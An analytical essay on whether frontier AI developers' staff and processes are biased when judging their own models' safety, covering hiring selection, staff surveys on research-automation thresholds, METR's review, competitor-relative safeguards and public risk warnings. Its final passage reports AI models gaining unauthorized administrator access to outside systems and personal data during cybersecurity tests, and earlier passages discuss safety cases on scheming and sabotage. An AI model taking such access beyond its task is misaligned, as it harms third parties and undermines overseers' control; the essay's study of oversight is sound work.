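Selection in hiring and departures can give a company a majority of staff who expect AI to transform the world soon, even if most researchers with that belief never join. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI researchers expect this to happen within ten years. If 20% of these believers and 5% of the other researchers join a frontier developer, it hires 40 from each group. Half of its staff then hold the belief, compared with 17% of the researchers who didn't join. If 10% of the believers and 20% of the others leave each year and nobody replaces them, believers will make up nearly 60% of the staff after three years.

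Some evidence of this kind of sorting dates from before today's companies dominated the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* compared published forecasts of human-level AI. People working on artificial general intelligence expected it about two decades sooner than other AI researchers, and AI researchers expected it sooner than people outside the field. AI Impacts argues that optimists are more likely to choose this work, so their forecasts will be too early even if the work itself doesn't mislead them.

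It also acknowledges that expertise could explain the gap, so two decades is more like an upper limit on the bias than an estimate of it. The samples were small, with 13 statements from general-intelligence researchers and 16 from other AI researchers since 2000.

Selection can also make a company less careful than the people in it, and the company could speed up even if everyone there privately preferred to slow down. The most worried people don't apply. Some employees object to a release, find that their projects get less computing power, and leave. Managers promote people who ship products on time, without deciding to promote the less cautious. The few employees who know most about a danger may work in a separate team, and each may reason that someone less worried would replace her if she resigned.

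The company's finances also favor taking risks. Its shareholders can lose no more on their shares than they invested, whether the company goes bankrupt or causes a catastrophe. So a risky release that might save the company can look better financially than a cautious delay that might ruin it.

This account is plausible but hard to refute, because a critic who finds no sign of biased hiring can always propose a subtler filter. It also doesn't require employees to disagree with their company. Many may sincerely share its founding belief that keeping it in business makes the world safer. Others may have no strong view about where AI is heading and see their work as an ordinary job, especially at a company that is growing fast.

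### Laboratories and universities

The interviews by Field and colleagues give the most direct comparison between frontier developers and universities. In August and September 2025 they spoke to 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about whether AI could take over AI research and so speed up its own development. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had left one, nine were at universities, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

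Most of those at frontier developers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement. University researchers were more divided, and several thought automation would require conceptual breakthroughs. The two groups also described different rules about what people could say. A researcher at a frontier developer reported that its leaders themselves brought up the dangers and encouraged staff to discuss them. A doctoral student said that someone who raised the subject at a university risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that skepticism was part of academic culture and that academics took a failure to criticize as a sign of ignorance.

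Universities also have an identity, which may lead their researchers to discount evidence of rapid progress, much as a developer's identity leads its staff to discount evidence of a slowdown. The gap between the two groups' views doesn't show which group is biased, or whether both are. A former employee of a frontier developer defended the insiders' view by arguing that they had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. That is a reasonable argument if they remember the true objections as clearly as the false ones.

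These interviews can't establish how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% agreed to take part. They found ten of the 25 participants through professional contacts and recommendations, and chose another seven because they had published on topics such as self-improving AI. They used Claude, a product of one of the companies under study, to sort the answers into categories for their charts. Their sample prompt included the kind of organization each person worked for, which could have influenced how Claude classified ambiguous answers.

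Larger surveys find smaller differences. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4,260 responses from mid-2024. Researchers at companies were more likely than those elsewhere to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as one would expect if their position made them less worried. But they were also more likely to name hype as their greatest concern (7% compared with 4%), which is unexpected if their employers gain from it. Similar proportions in every sector thought computer scientists were best placed to understand the risks.

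Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate statements from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. The average answers were:

| Statement | Industry | Universities | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 2.29 | 2.40 | 3.57 |
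| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.14 |

Industry and university respondents gave similar answers, but safety researchers differed sharply from both on the first two statements. Respondents' field of work seems to matter more here than their employer. Selection is an obvious explanation for the difference, because people enter safety research because they are worried, and most of those sampled came from a single fellowship program.

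Neither Field's survey nor the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel separates frontier developers from other companies, so the industry results of both could hide a difference between them. Only about 18 of Field's respondents worked in industry. The surveys are therefore good evidence that commercial employment in general has little effect on these views, but not that working at OpenAI or Anthropic does.

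### Whether people change their views on leaving

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, resigned from Google in the spring of 2023 after ten years there. He said he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering how that affected Google. He was already worried before he left, which suggests that his job had not been holding back his beliefs.

Geoffrey Hinton was worried about AI before he left Google. In March 2023, he told CBS that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or less. He also said it was not inconceivable that AI could wipe out humanity. He attributed his change of mind partly to GPT-4 and PaLM, a Google model that could explain why a joke was funny. Anyone could pay to use GPT-4, and Google had published PaLM's explanations a year earlier, so he was reacting largely to evidence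 that outsiders could see too.

Leaving Google changed how freely Hinton spoke more than it changed what he believed. His job there evidently hadn't stopped him from reaching an alarming conclusion, though it might have delayed it. He was also 75 and famous, so he had less to lose than most employees. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had used much the same argument to justify starting their companies.

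Other departures suggest that people lose faith in a particular company more readily than they change their beliefs about the technology. Daniel Kokotajlo published a scenario of rapid AI progress in 2021, joined OpenAI the next year, and left in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. A year later he and several colleagues published another such scenario, *AI 2027*. He expected rapid progress before he took the job and after he left it, as one would expect from selection. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, whose founders had also concluded that a different developer would be safer.

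Leike and Anthropic's founders moved from one frontier developer to another, so they are a poor test of whether the founding belief fades once people are no longer paid to hold it. People who leave the industry altogether would be a better test, but they have less reason to make their views public. For years, until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused to make that promise. OpenAI then dropped the condition and said it had never taken back anyone's shares, but the silence of people who left before then is not evidence that they still agreed with the company.

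## How a developer decides that its own model is safe enough

A frontier developer usually decides for itself whether a new model is too dangerous to release, or what protections it needs first. Its staff know the model better than anyone outside, but they have also spent months building it, and a delay would cost their company sales and give rivals time to catch up.

Most developers have published a policy for deciding whether a model is safe enough. They name abilities that would make a model dangerous, test for them, and promise stronger safeguards for any model that has them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers also write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer typically writes one before a major decision, and an independent reviewer checks it.

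Anthropic's judgments since November 2025 about whether Claude can do a junior AI researcher's job are unusually well documented. The question matters because an AI that could do that job might greatly speed up AI development, leaving people less time to deal with the risks.

### Setting the threshold

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found such thresholds in nine. The most common thresholds concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

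A vague threshold leaves a lot to judgment. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology applies to a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Two people could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the help was meaningful. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science of measuring these risks is young. That is a fair reason, since a numerical threshold set too early may be based on the wrong measure. But the flexibility also lets a company decide what its threshold means after seeing the results.

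*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. The scores measure only written policies, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly.

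Anthropic's threshold for AI research is more concrete than most. A model crosses the threshold if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Anthropic chose this wording before it tested the models in question, which limits how much a wish to release them could have influenced it. But the threshold is very high. METR later objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without crossing it, for example by running every experiment while people chose the overall direction.

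### Choosing tests and drawing out ability

A model can often do more than a test shows. Better tools, clearer instructions or several attempts at each task may raise its score greatly. Researchers call the effort to get a model's best performance "elicitation". When researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic once got 0.21 from a Claude model on part of a research test where METR had already got 0.51 from the same model.

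A developer's wish to release a model can affect its scores on tests of dangerous abilities even if nobody cheats. A low score is welcome news, so a tester has little reason to look for mistakes in the test, while she would probably check a high score for them. It is also unclear when she has tried hard enough to get the model to show an ability, so she may stop when she reaches her deadline.

Anthropic takes some precautions against underestimating its models. It tests several versions of each one, including some without safety training, and counts the best score any of them achieves. But in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high on one test with an experimental scaffold (software that organizes a model's work) as with the standard one. Anthropic also disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that was testing it. It warned that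 teams in that position may accept changes they don't fully understand.

After running the tests, a company has to explain why the scores mean that the model is safe. Critics complained in 2025 that published reports often omitted this explanation. OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on most of the biology tests it reported, yet OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached the High threshold and didn't explain which results would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro's knowledge of weapons but didn't compare the scores with people's. Both companies' conclusions may have been correct, because answering questions about biology is easier than guiding a novice through laboratory work. But if a company never says what a failing score would be, almost any score can seem to justify a release.

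Anthropic built a set of tasks resembling its own researchers' work to test whether a model had crossed its threshold for AI research. It decided in advance that a score below 0.6 would rule this out. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604.

### Asking the staff

A score above 0.6 meant only that Anthropic had to look more closely at whether Opus 4.5 could do a researcher's job. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety and capability report for Opus 4.5, describes a survey of 18 of its own technical staff, most of them among the 30 heaviest users of its programming tool, Claude Code. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own work, and Anthropic then asked them whether it could completely automate a junior researcher.

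Anthropic would consider the threshold ruled out if fewer than half of the respondents said yes and their median estimate of how much the model raised their productivity was below threefold. None of them said yes, although two called the model, with caveats, a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher.

Under this rule, eight of the 18 experienced researchers could have said that the model was able to replace a junior colleague without the survey counting against it. If that happened, it would seem more sensible to ask the eight what they had seen than to record only that they were outvoted.

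The survey became one of the main grounds for the decision on Opus 4.6, because the model had exceeded most of the limits Anthropic had set for its tests. This time Anthropic asked 16 people whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none believed the model met the threshold, but five had initially chosen an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted those five and said that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

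METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was that 15 of 16 people said the model fell short, some only after a follow-up. More seriously, the lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Even if all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could do the job, they would have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the threshold had been met.

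The follow-ups could also reduce the number of worrying answers but not increase it, because Anthropic contacted only the people who had given them. It would not have contacted someone who misread the question and chose the lowest answer by mistake. METR found the survey's wording a little leading. The survey's title named the safety level at stake, and the most important question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard to change an answer.

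METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording and an answer option for people who thought the chance was below 1%. It also doubted that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their own work, however well a survey is worded.

Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR relied on its own tests and on the absence of any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field after months of use. Anthropic couldn't have had those months of evidence when it released the model. Its decision was probably right, but the evidence it presented was inadequate.

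The employees had reasons to lean toward "yes" as well as "no". A "no" would make it easier for Anthropic to release the model, and people may not like to think that software can do a colleague's job. But Anthropic had picked many of the first group because they used Claude a great deal, and such people may overrate it. The possible answers and the one-sided follow-ups are therefore better grounds for criticism than anyone's motives. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic had also promised that every clearly more capable model would get the kind of risk report required for crossing the threshold, even if the model hadn't crossed it, so it had less to gain from a "no".

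In April 2026 Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. One of the 18 employees it surveyed thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an outside summary of the assessment, the model reached the top of every automated test of research ability. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than in any earlier assessment.

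The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos the System Card*, objected that Anthropic had asked whether the results were consistent with the model being below the threshold for a dangerous ability, when it should have asked whether they ruled out the model being above it. A result is evidence against a dangerous ability only if a model with that ability would be less likely to produce it. Top marks on every test are what one would expect from a model above the threshold, so Anthropic had to rely on other evidence, such as its employees' impressions. These are ambiguous, which leaves more room for the motivated reasoning that Kunda described.

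### Agents and auditors

Employees who want to be fair may still be unable to set their role aside. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this on 139 professional auditors. The auditors read five borderline cases and decided whether to approve each company's accounting. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%.

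The difference is small, but the auditors had several reasons to be on guard. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice. The clients were also hypothetical, so no auditor could lose business by saying no to them.

In a second experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. All four read the same file about a company that was for sale. After advising their side, the agents privately told the experimenters what they really thought the company was worth. They earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of professors had estimated. On average, the sellers' agents said $17.6 million and the buyers' agents said $9.8 million.

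The agents knew that their role had affected their estimates, but they underestimated the effect. Those working for sellers thought it had raised their estimate by $0.89 million, and those working for buyers thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Those two effects add up to about $1 million, but the gap between the two groups' estimates was nearly $8 million.

Some agents received a flat fee, so they had nothing to gain from favoring their side. Their private estimates favored it anyway, and Moore and colleagues found no significant difference between these estimates and those of agents whose pay depended on the sale price. In a third experiment, every agent received a flat fee, and the two sides' estimates still differed by about $5 million. In that experiment, 57% of agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% of the estimates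 were.

If this applies to AI companies, taking away safety testers' shares would not be enough to make them impartial, because working on the company's behalf could by itself bias them. But each experiment had only 56 agents, divided among six conditions, too few to rule out an effect of money. The $3 reward may also have been too small to make people try hard. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest can compromise professionals without their noticing.

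### The space shuttle

The space shuttle is a well-known case of managers misjudging the safety of their own technology. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger and its crew. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

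Challenger broke apart on the program's 25th flight. The chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights is:

- at 1 in 100 per flight: 1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 22%
- at 1 in 100,000 per flight: 1 − 0.99999²⁵ ≈ 0.025%

So the accident was almost 900 times more likely if the engineers were right. When the program ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, about 1 in 68.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have strategically misstated the risk to assure the government of NASA's success and keep its funding. Or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would show that they hardly communicated with their engineers. Feynman collected these opinions after the accident, so hindsight may have raised the engineers' figures. The managers and engineers also differed in knowledge, not just interests, so the shuttle is weaker evidence than the experiments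 about how a role affects judgment. But the shuttle case involved professionals making real decisions about people's lives.

Feynman also criticized NASA for discounting warning signs. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, but officials came to accept the damage because those flights had returned safely. He compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

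AI developers have also begun to justify new releases by pointing to earlier ones. In May 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argued that it was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low risk from misaligned goals. This is a better argument than NASA's, because a less capable model can usually do less harm and tests can compare the two. But if Anthropic misjudged the earlier model, it will repeat the mistake with the later one.

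Anthropic is also less certain about some of its recent judgments. In *Claude Fable 5*, its report on that model, it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

### Comparing risk with competitors' models

Several developers have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that by October 2025 the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all measured, or appeared to measure, risk partly against other companies' models.

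Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to lower its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could also lower them if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and it said it would then press for regulation in the United States. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. It promised to announce any such change, to make it only if overall risk wouldn't rise meaningfully, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other company's. Meta's most serious threshold applies only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model", so whether a model reaches it seems to depend partly on what others have released.

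The companies argue that if a dangerous model is already available, adding safeguards to another one just like it protects hardly anyone. Safeguards also cost money and take time, so a careful company could lose customers to a careless one without making the world safer.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can tell when this argument applies. It would have to know how capable the rival's model is and how well the rival protects it, but developers struggle to measure both for their own models and keep some safeguards secret. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of people using a model, so a second careless company would add to them. Small increases in risk also compound. If companies take turns relaxing their safeguards and each change raises the risk by 5%, ten changes will raise it by 63%.

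A company selling its product would like to believe that its rivals' models are weak, but these clauses also give a company that wants to drop an expensive safeguard an incentive to believe that a rival's model is powerful and badly protected. People who joined their company because they thought it was the responsible one can easily believe that a rival's model is badly protected.

The clauses permit companies to lower their safeguards, but they aren't evidence that any company has done so. Google DeepMind removed the broadest version of its clause in September 2025, though it kept a narrower one about security. Anthropic has since replaced its policy, and Mythos Preview was the first model it judged under the new one, according to *Overview*, a page from the same outside summary. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered how large the risk would be if every developer had models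 and practices like its own. This comparison is stricter because a company can't pass it by pointing to a more careless developer.

### Who approves the release, and who checks

At Anthropic, one group of employees tests the model and writes a report, and a separate team criticizes it. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide which safeguards the model needs. The chief executive is also responsible for the company's revenue. Few other developers describe even this much separation. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic documented a position like an executive risk officer, and that seven of the 12 policies they graded earned no credit for involving internal auditors. Many policies state that the company "may consider" a major step such as pausing development, but don't make clear who could require it.

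Executives sometimes choose the inconvenient answer. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards while it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

Barrett and colleagues argue that writing a safety case is an example of motivated reasoning, because the developer sets out to show that its system is safe. They propose letting the writers argue for safety as strongly as possible while other people look for flaws. The writers would first challenge their own work, for instance by imagining that the case had failed and asking why. Colleagues who had not helped write it would then challenge it, followed by outsiders, and the writers would revise it after each round. The writers could also use a checklist of common biases, for example to check whether they have looked for evidence against their claim.

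The opposing biases should at least partly cancel out. But the comparison with a court is incomplete, because the chief executive of an AI company makes the final decision and, unlike a judge, has a stake in it.

Anthropic had an internal team critique its 2025 report on the risk that Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a speaker from the company said the team had the same information as the report's writers. The team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. Colleagues can catch mistakes, but they work for the same company, and in the experiments that was enough to shift people's private estimates.

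*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's safety case, its argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. They found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" and had supported one important premise with an intuitive analogy instead of evidence. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to release the model. They still thought it was more explicit than most public justifications, and they could criticize it only because DeepMind had published it.

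Outside reviewers often depend on the company for information and for permission to publish. Ezell and Bucknall warn in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* that developers can influence what research is done, who sees it, how credible it looks and whether anyone acknowledges the risk. They draw parallels with the tobacco, drug and chemical industries. METR saw confidential material for its review of the Opus 4.6 survey, but Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR hopes to end such vetoes. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never appeared.

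METR's review came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6. METR officially began the review on March 6, 2026, about a month after the release, and sent Anthropic the finished version on April 27. Anthropic had published its assessment of Mythos Preview, a more capable model, almost three weeks earlier.

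## Whether developers exaggerate or play down the danger

AI developers judge whether each model is safe to release, but their leaders also make much larger claims in public, including that AI could one day kill everyone. Some people who distrust these claims think developers exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful and to shape regulation. Others think developers play it down to keep selling.

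### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks added that senior employees were generally the most concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces all three posts. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning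 That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), Hubinger also said that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about later systems able to improve themselves, but most headlines left this out.

Dario Amodei warned that, without more work on safeguards, AI agents acting together might be able to seize control of the internet within a year, perhaps within six months, and he called for the industry to slow down (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). Sam Altman agreed about the "need to pace the frontier" (Hindustan Times, 2026, *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CBS there was a "0% chance" that the world would end in 2030, and said of the people warning about it that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).

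### Fear as marketing

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Scott Alexander, 2026) rejects three versions of the charge that developers exaggerate the danger of AI. One is that fear helps sell the product, because an AI clever enough to kill everyone must also be clever enough to run a business. Another is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. The most popular is that fear leads governments to trust only a few large companies with AI and shut out everyone else.

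The view that developers exaggerate the danger has some merit. Anthropic courts business customers by emphasizing safety, and Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, writes that the technology's combination of enormous risk and potential is in some ways the company's main selling point. Anthropic's reputation for taking the danger seriously also helps it recruit, and helped attract Coxon.

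Alexander replies that AI experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He also points out that the leaders of AI companies were already giving these warnings before they had companies. Altman, for example, wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

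These are good reasons to think the companies didn't invent the fear. They are weaker evidence about how the companies use it, since an executive can hold a belief for years and still choose to mention it when doing so helps her company.

Alexander also argues that such a plot would be stupid. State of AI adds that no bank selling a company's shares wants the company's head of alignment to announce, weeks before investors hear the pitch, that the company has no plan. That makes it unlikely that Anthropic arranged Hubinger's post. But the post didn't visibly hurt the sale. Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Investors may have bought the shares because of the warnings, despite them, or without thinking much about them.

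Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms, in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Those who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments can't show whether such warnings distract lawmakers and newspapers, which have limited time and space.

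If developers were using fear to shut out competitors, they would be expected to support rules that cost small companies more than large ones. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed a California safety law whose main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes Anthropic but not start-ups. Other critics think Anthropic wants too little regulation. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on an effective altruism forum, they accuse it of appearing to support strong oversight while opposing independent agencies and enforcement before any harm has occurred. Huang has a third theory, that the companies want relief from existing laws. He may have had antitrust law in mind, since competitors who agree to slow down could be breaking it.

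### Saying less than they believe

Coxon made the opposite accusation. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to "sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. One unusual reason to believe him is that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in it would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. But he had worked at Anthropic for only four months (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026), so he may have heard few of its executives speak privately. He called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it was under, but he didn't call it fake (The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

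Altman gave a public example of this softening in May 2023. At a Senate hearing, Richard Blumenthal read Altman's 2015 sentence back to him, suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs, and asked about those. Altman talked about jobs. When another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, which is much milder than a threat to humanity's existence. But later that month he signed a one-sentence public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so he wasn't hiding the belief.

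Amodei has explained why a worried person might choose calm words. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he criticized people for provoking a backlash by warning about AI in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". He wanted a sober discussion, although he thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". If he tones down his warnings so that people will listen, he may be right to do so, but the public hears less alarm than he feels.

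The charges of exaggerating and playing down the danger can both be true, because they are often about different things. A company could overstate what some future AI might do and understate what its present model does. The founding belief of companies such as Anthropic favors that combination. Hubinger's posts also fit it, since they put the risk at more than 10% for the decade but low for today's models. But an honest person who expected the danger to grow with capability would have written the same thing.

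### Predictions that could fail

Like any charge of bias, the claim that developers use fear to sell is empty if reassuring statements would count as proof of it too. A developer's warning can make the claim more probable only if the absence of a warning would make it less probable.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that Anthropic will stress extinction to investors if it uses fear to sell shares, and a 40% chance if it simply says what it believes. If it does stress extinction, the odds in favor of the fear theory double (0.8/0.4). If it doesn't, they fall to a third of what they were (0.2/0.6). These numbers are invented, but if stressing extinction is evidence for a theory, not stressing it must be evidence against that theory, because each theory's probabilities for the two outcomes must add up to 100%. A critic who would have called silence equally typical of a company using fear is giving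 both outcomes an 80% chance, which adds up to 160%.

So a critic has to say in advance which way a particular company should lean, to which audience and when. For example:

- If fear sells Claude, Anthropic's pitches to business customers in 2027 should mention catastrophic risk more often than its testimony to lawmakers does. If fear puts customers off, they should mention it less.
- If OpenAI uses fear to attract investors, Altman's warnings should become stronger in the months before it sells shares, which it expects to be ready to do in 2027, and weaker afterward. If it plays down danger for investors, the opposite should happen.
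- If Nvidia's chip sales determine what Huang says about danger, he should become more worried if governments ever start paying for safety work that needs a lot of chips.

An executive who says what she believes should give every audience about the same estimate of the danger and change it only when the evidence changes. A single change in tone just before a share sale would be weak evidence of bias, because she may be responding to real news. Comparing what she tells different audiences in the same week would be more informative.

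On September 9, 2026, weeks before Anthropic published its share prospectus, State of AI predicted that the company would describe catastrophic risk in terms of regulation, reputation and liability, unlike Hubinger. The prediction was mostly correct.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26. Risk factors, the section where a company tells investors what could go wrong, took up 93 of its 335 pages, or 28%. In the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI, they had taken up 38 of more than 250 pages, at most about 15%. Mills (2026) counts 69,800 words of risk factors for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta, which went public in 2012, in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. But Quantinuum had 50,400, and it makes quantum computers, which few people consider a threat to humanity. The length of the section therefore probably depends more on how lawyers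 draft it than on how dangerous the company's technology is.

According to Mills, no other company in modern history has included such extreme existential warnings in its risk factors. SpaceX warned investors about more ordinary problems with its Grok models, such as a "Spicy" image mode that could produce explicit pictures and lead to lawsuits, even though Elon Musk has put the risk of human extinction from AI as high as 20%. SpaceX is mainly a rocket and satellite company, so the difference may reflect how much of each business is AI as much as how worried its leaders are.

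ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the prospectus sentence that got the most attention. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" and says that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't build and operate it with appropriate safeguards. Hubinger had written that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". The prospectus sentence doesn't name anyone who holds the concern, gives no probability and adds a condition. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company is trying to sound as normal as possible and playing down the danger "quite a lot". He thinks it also played down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and five weeks later Anthropic did delay training its next model.

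American law explains much of the wording. Investors can sue if a prospectus contains a false statement about something important or leaves out something they needed to know, and the company is liable even for an innocent mistake. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, partly because it had found a security failure and still described such failures as something that could happen. A company therefore has good reason to disclose what has already gone wrong.

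Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". These admissions are embarrassing, specific and legally risky to get wrong, so they deserve more trust than a speech or a blog post.

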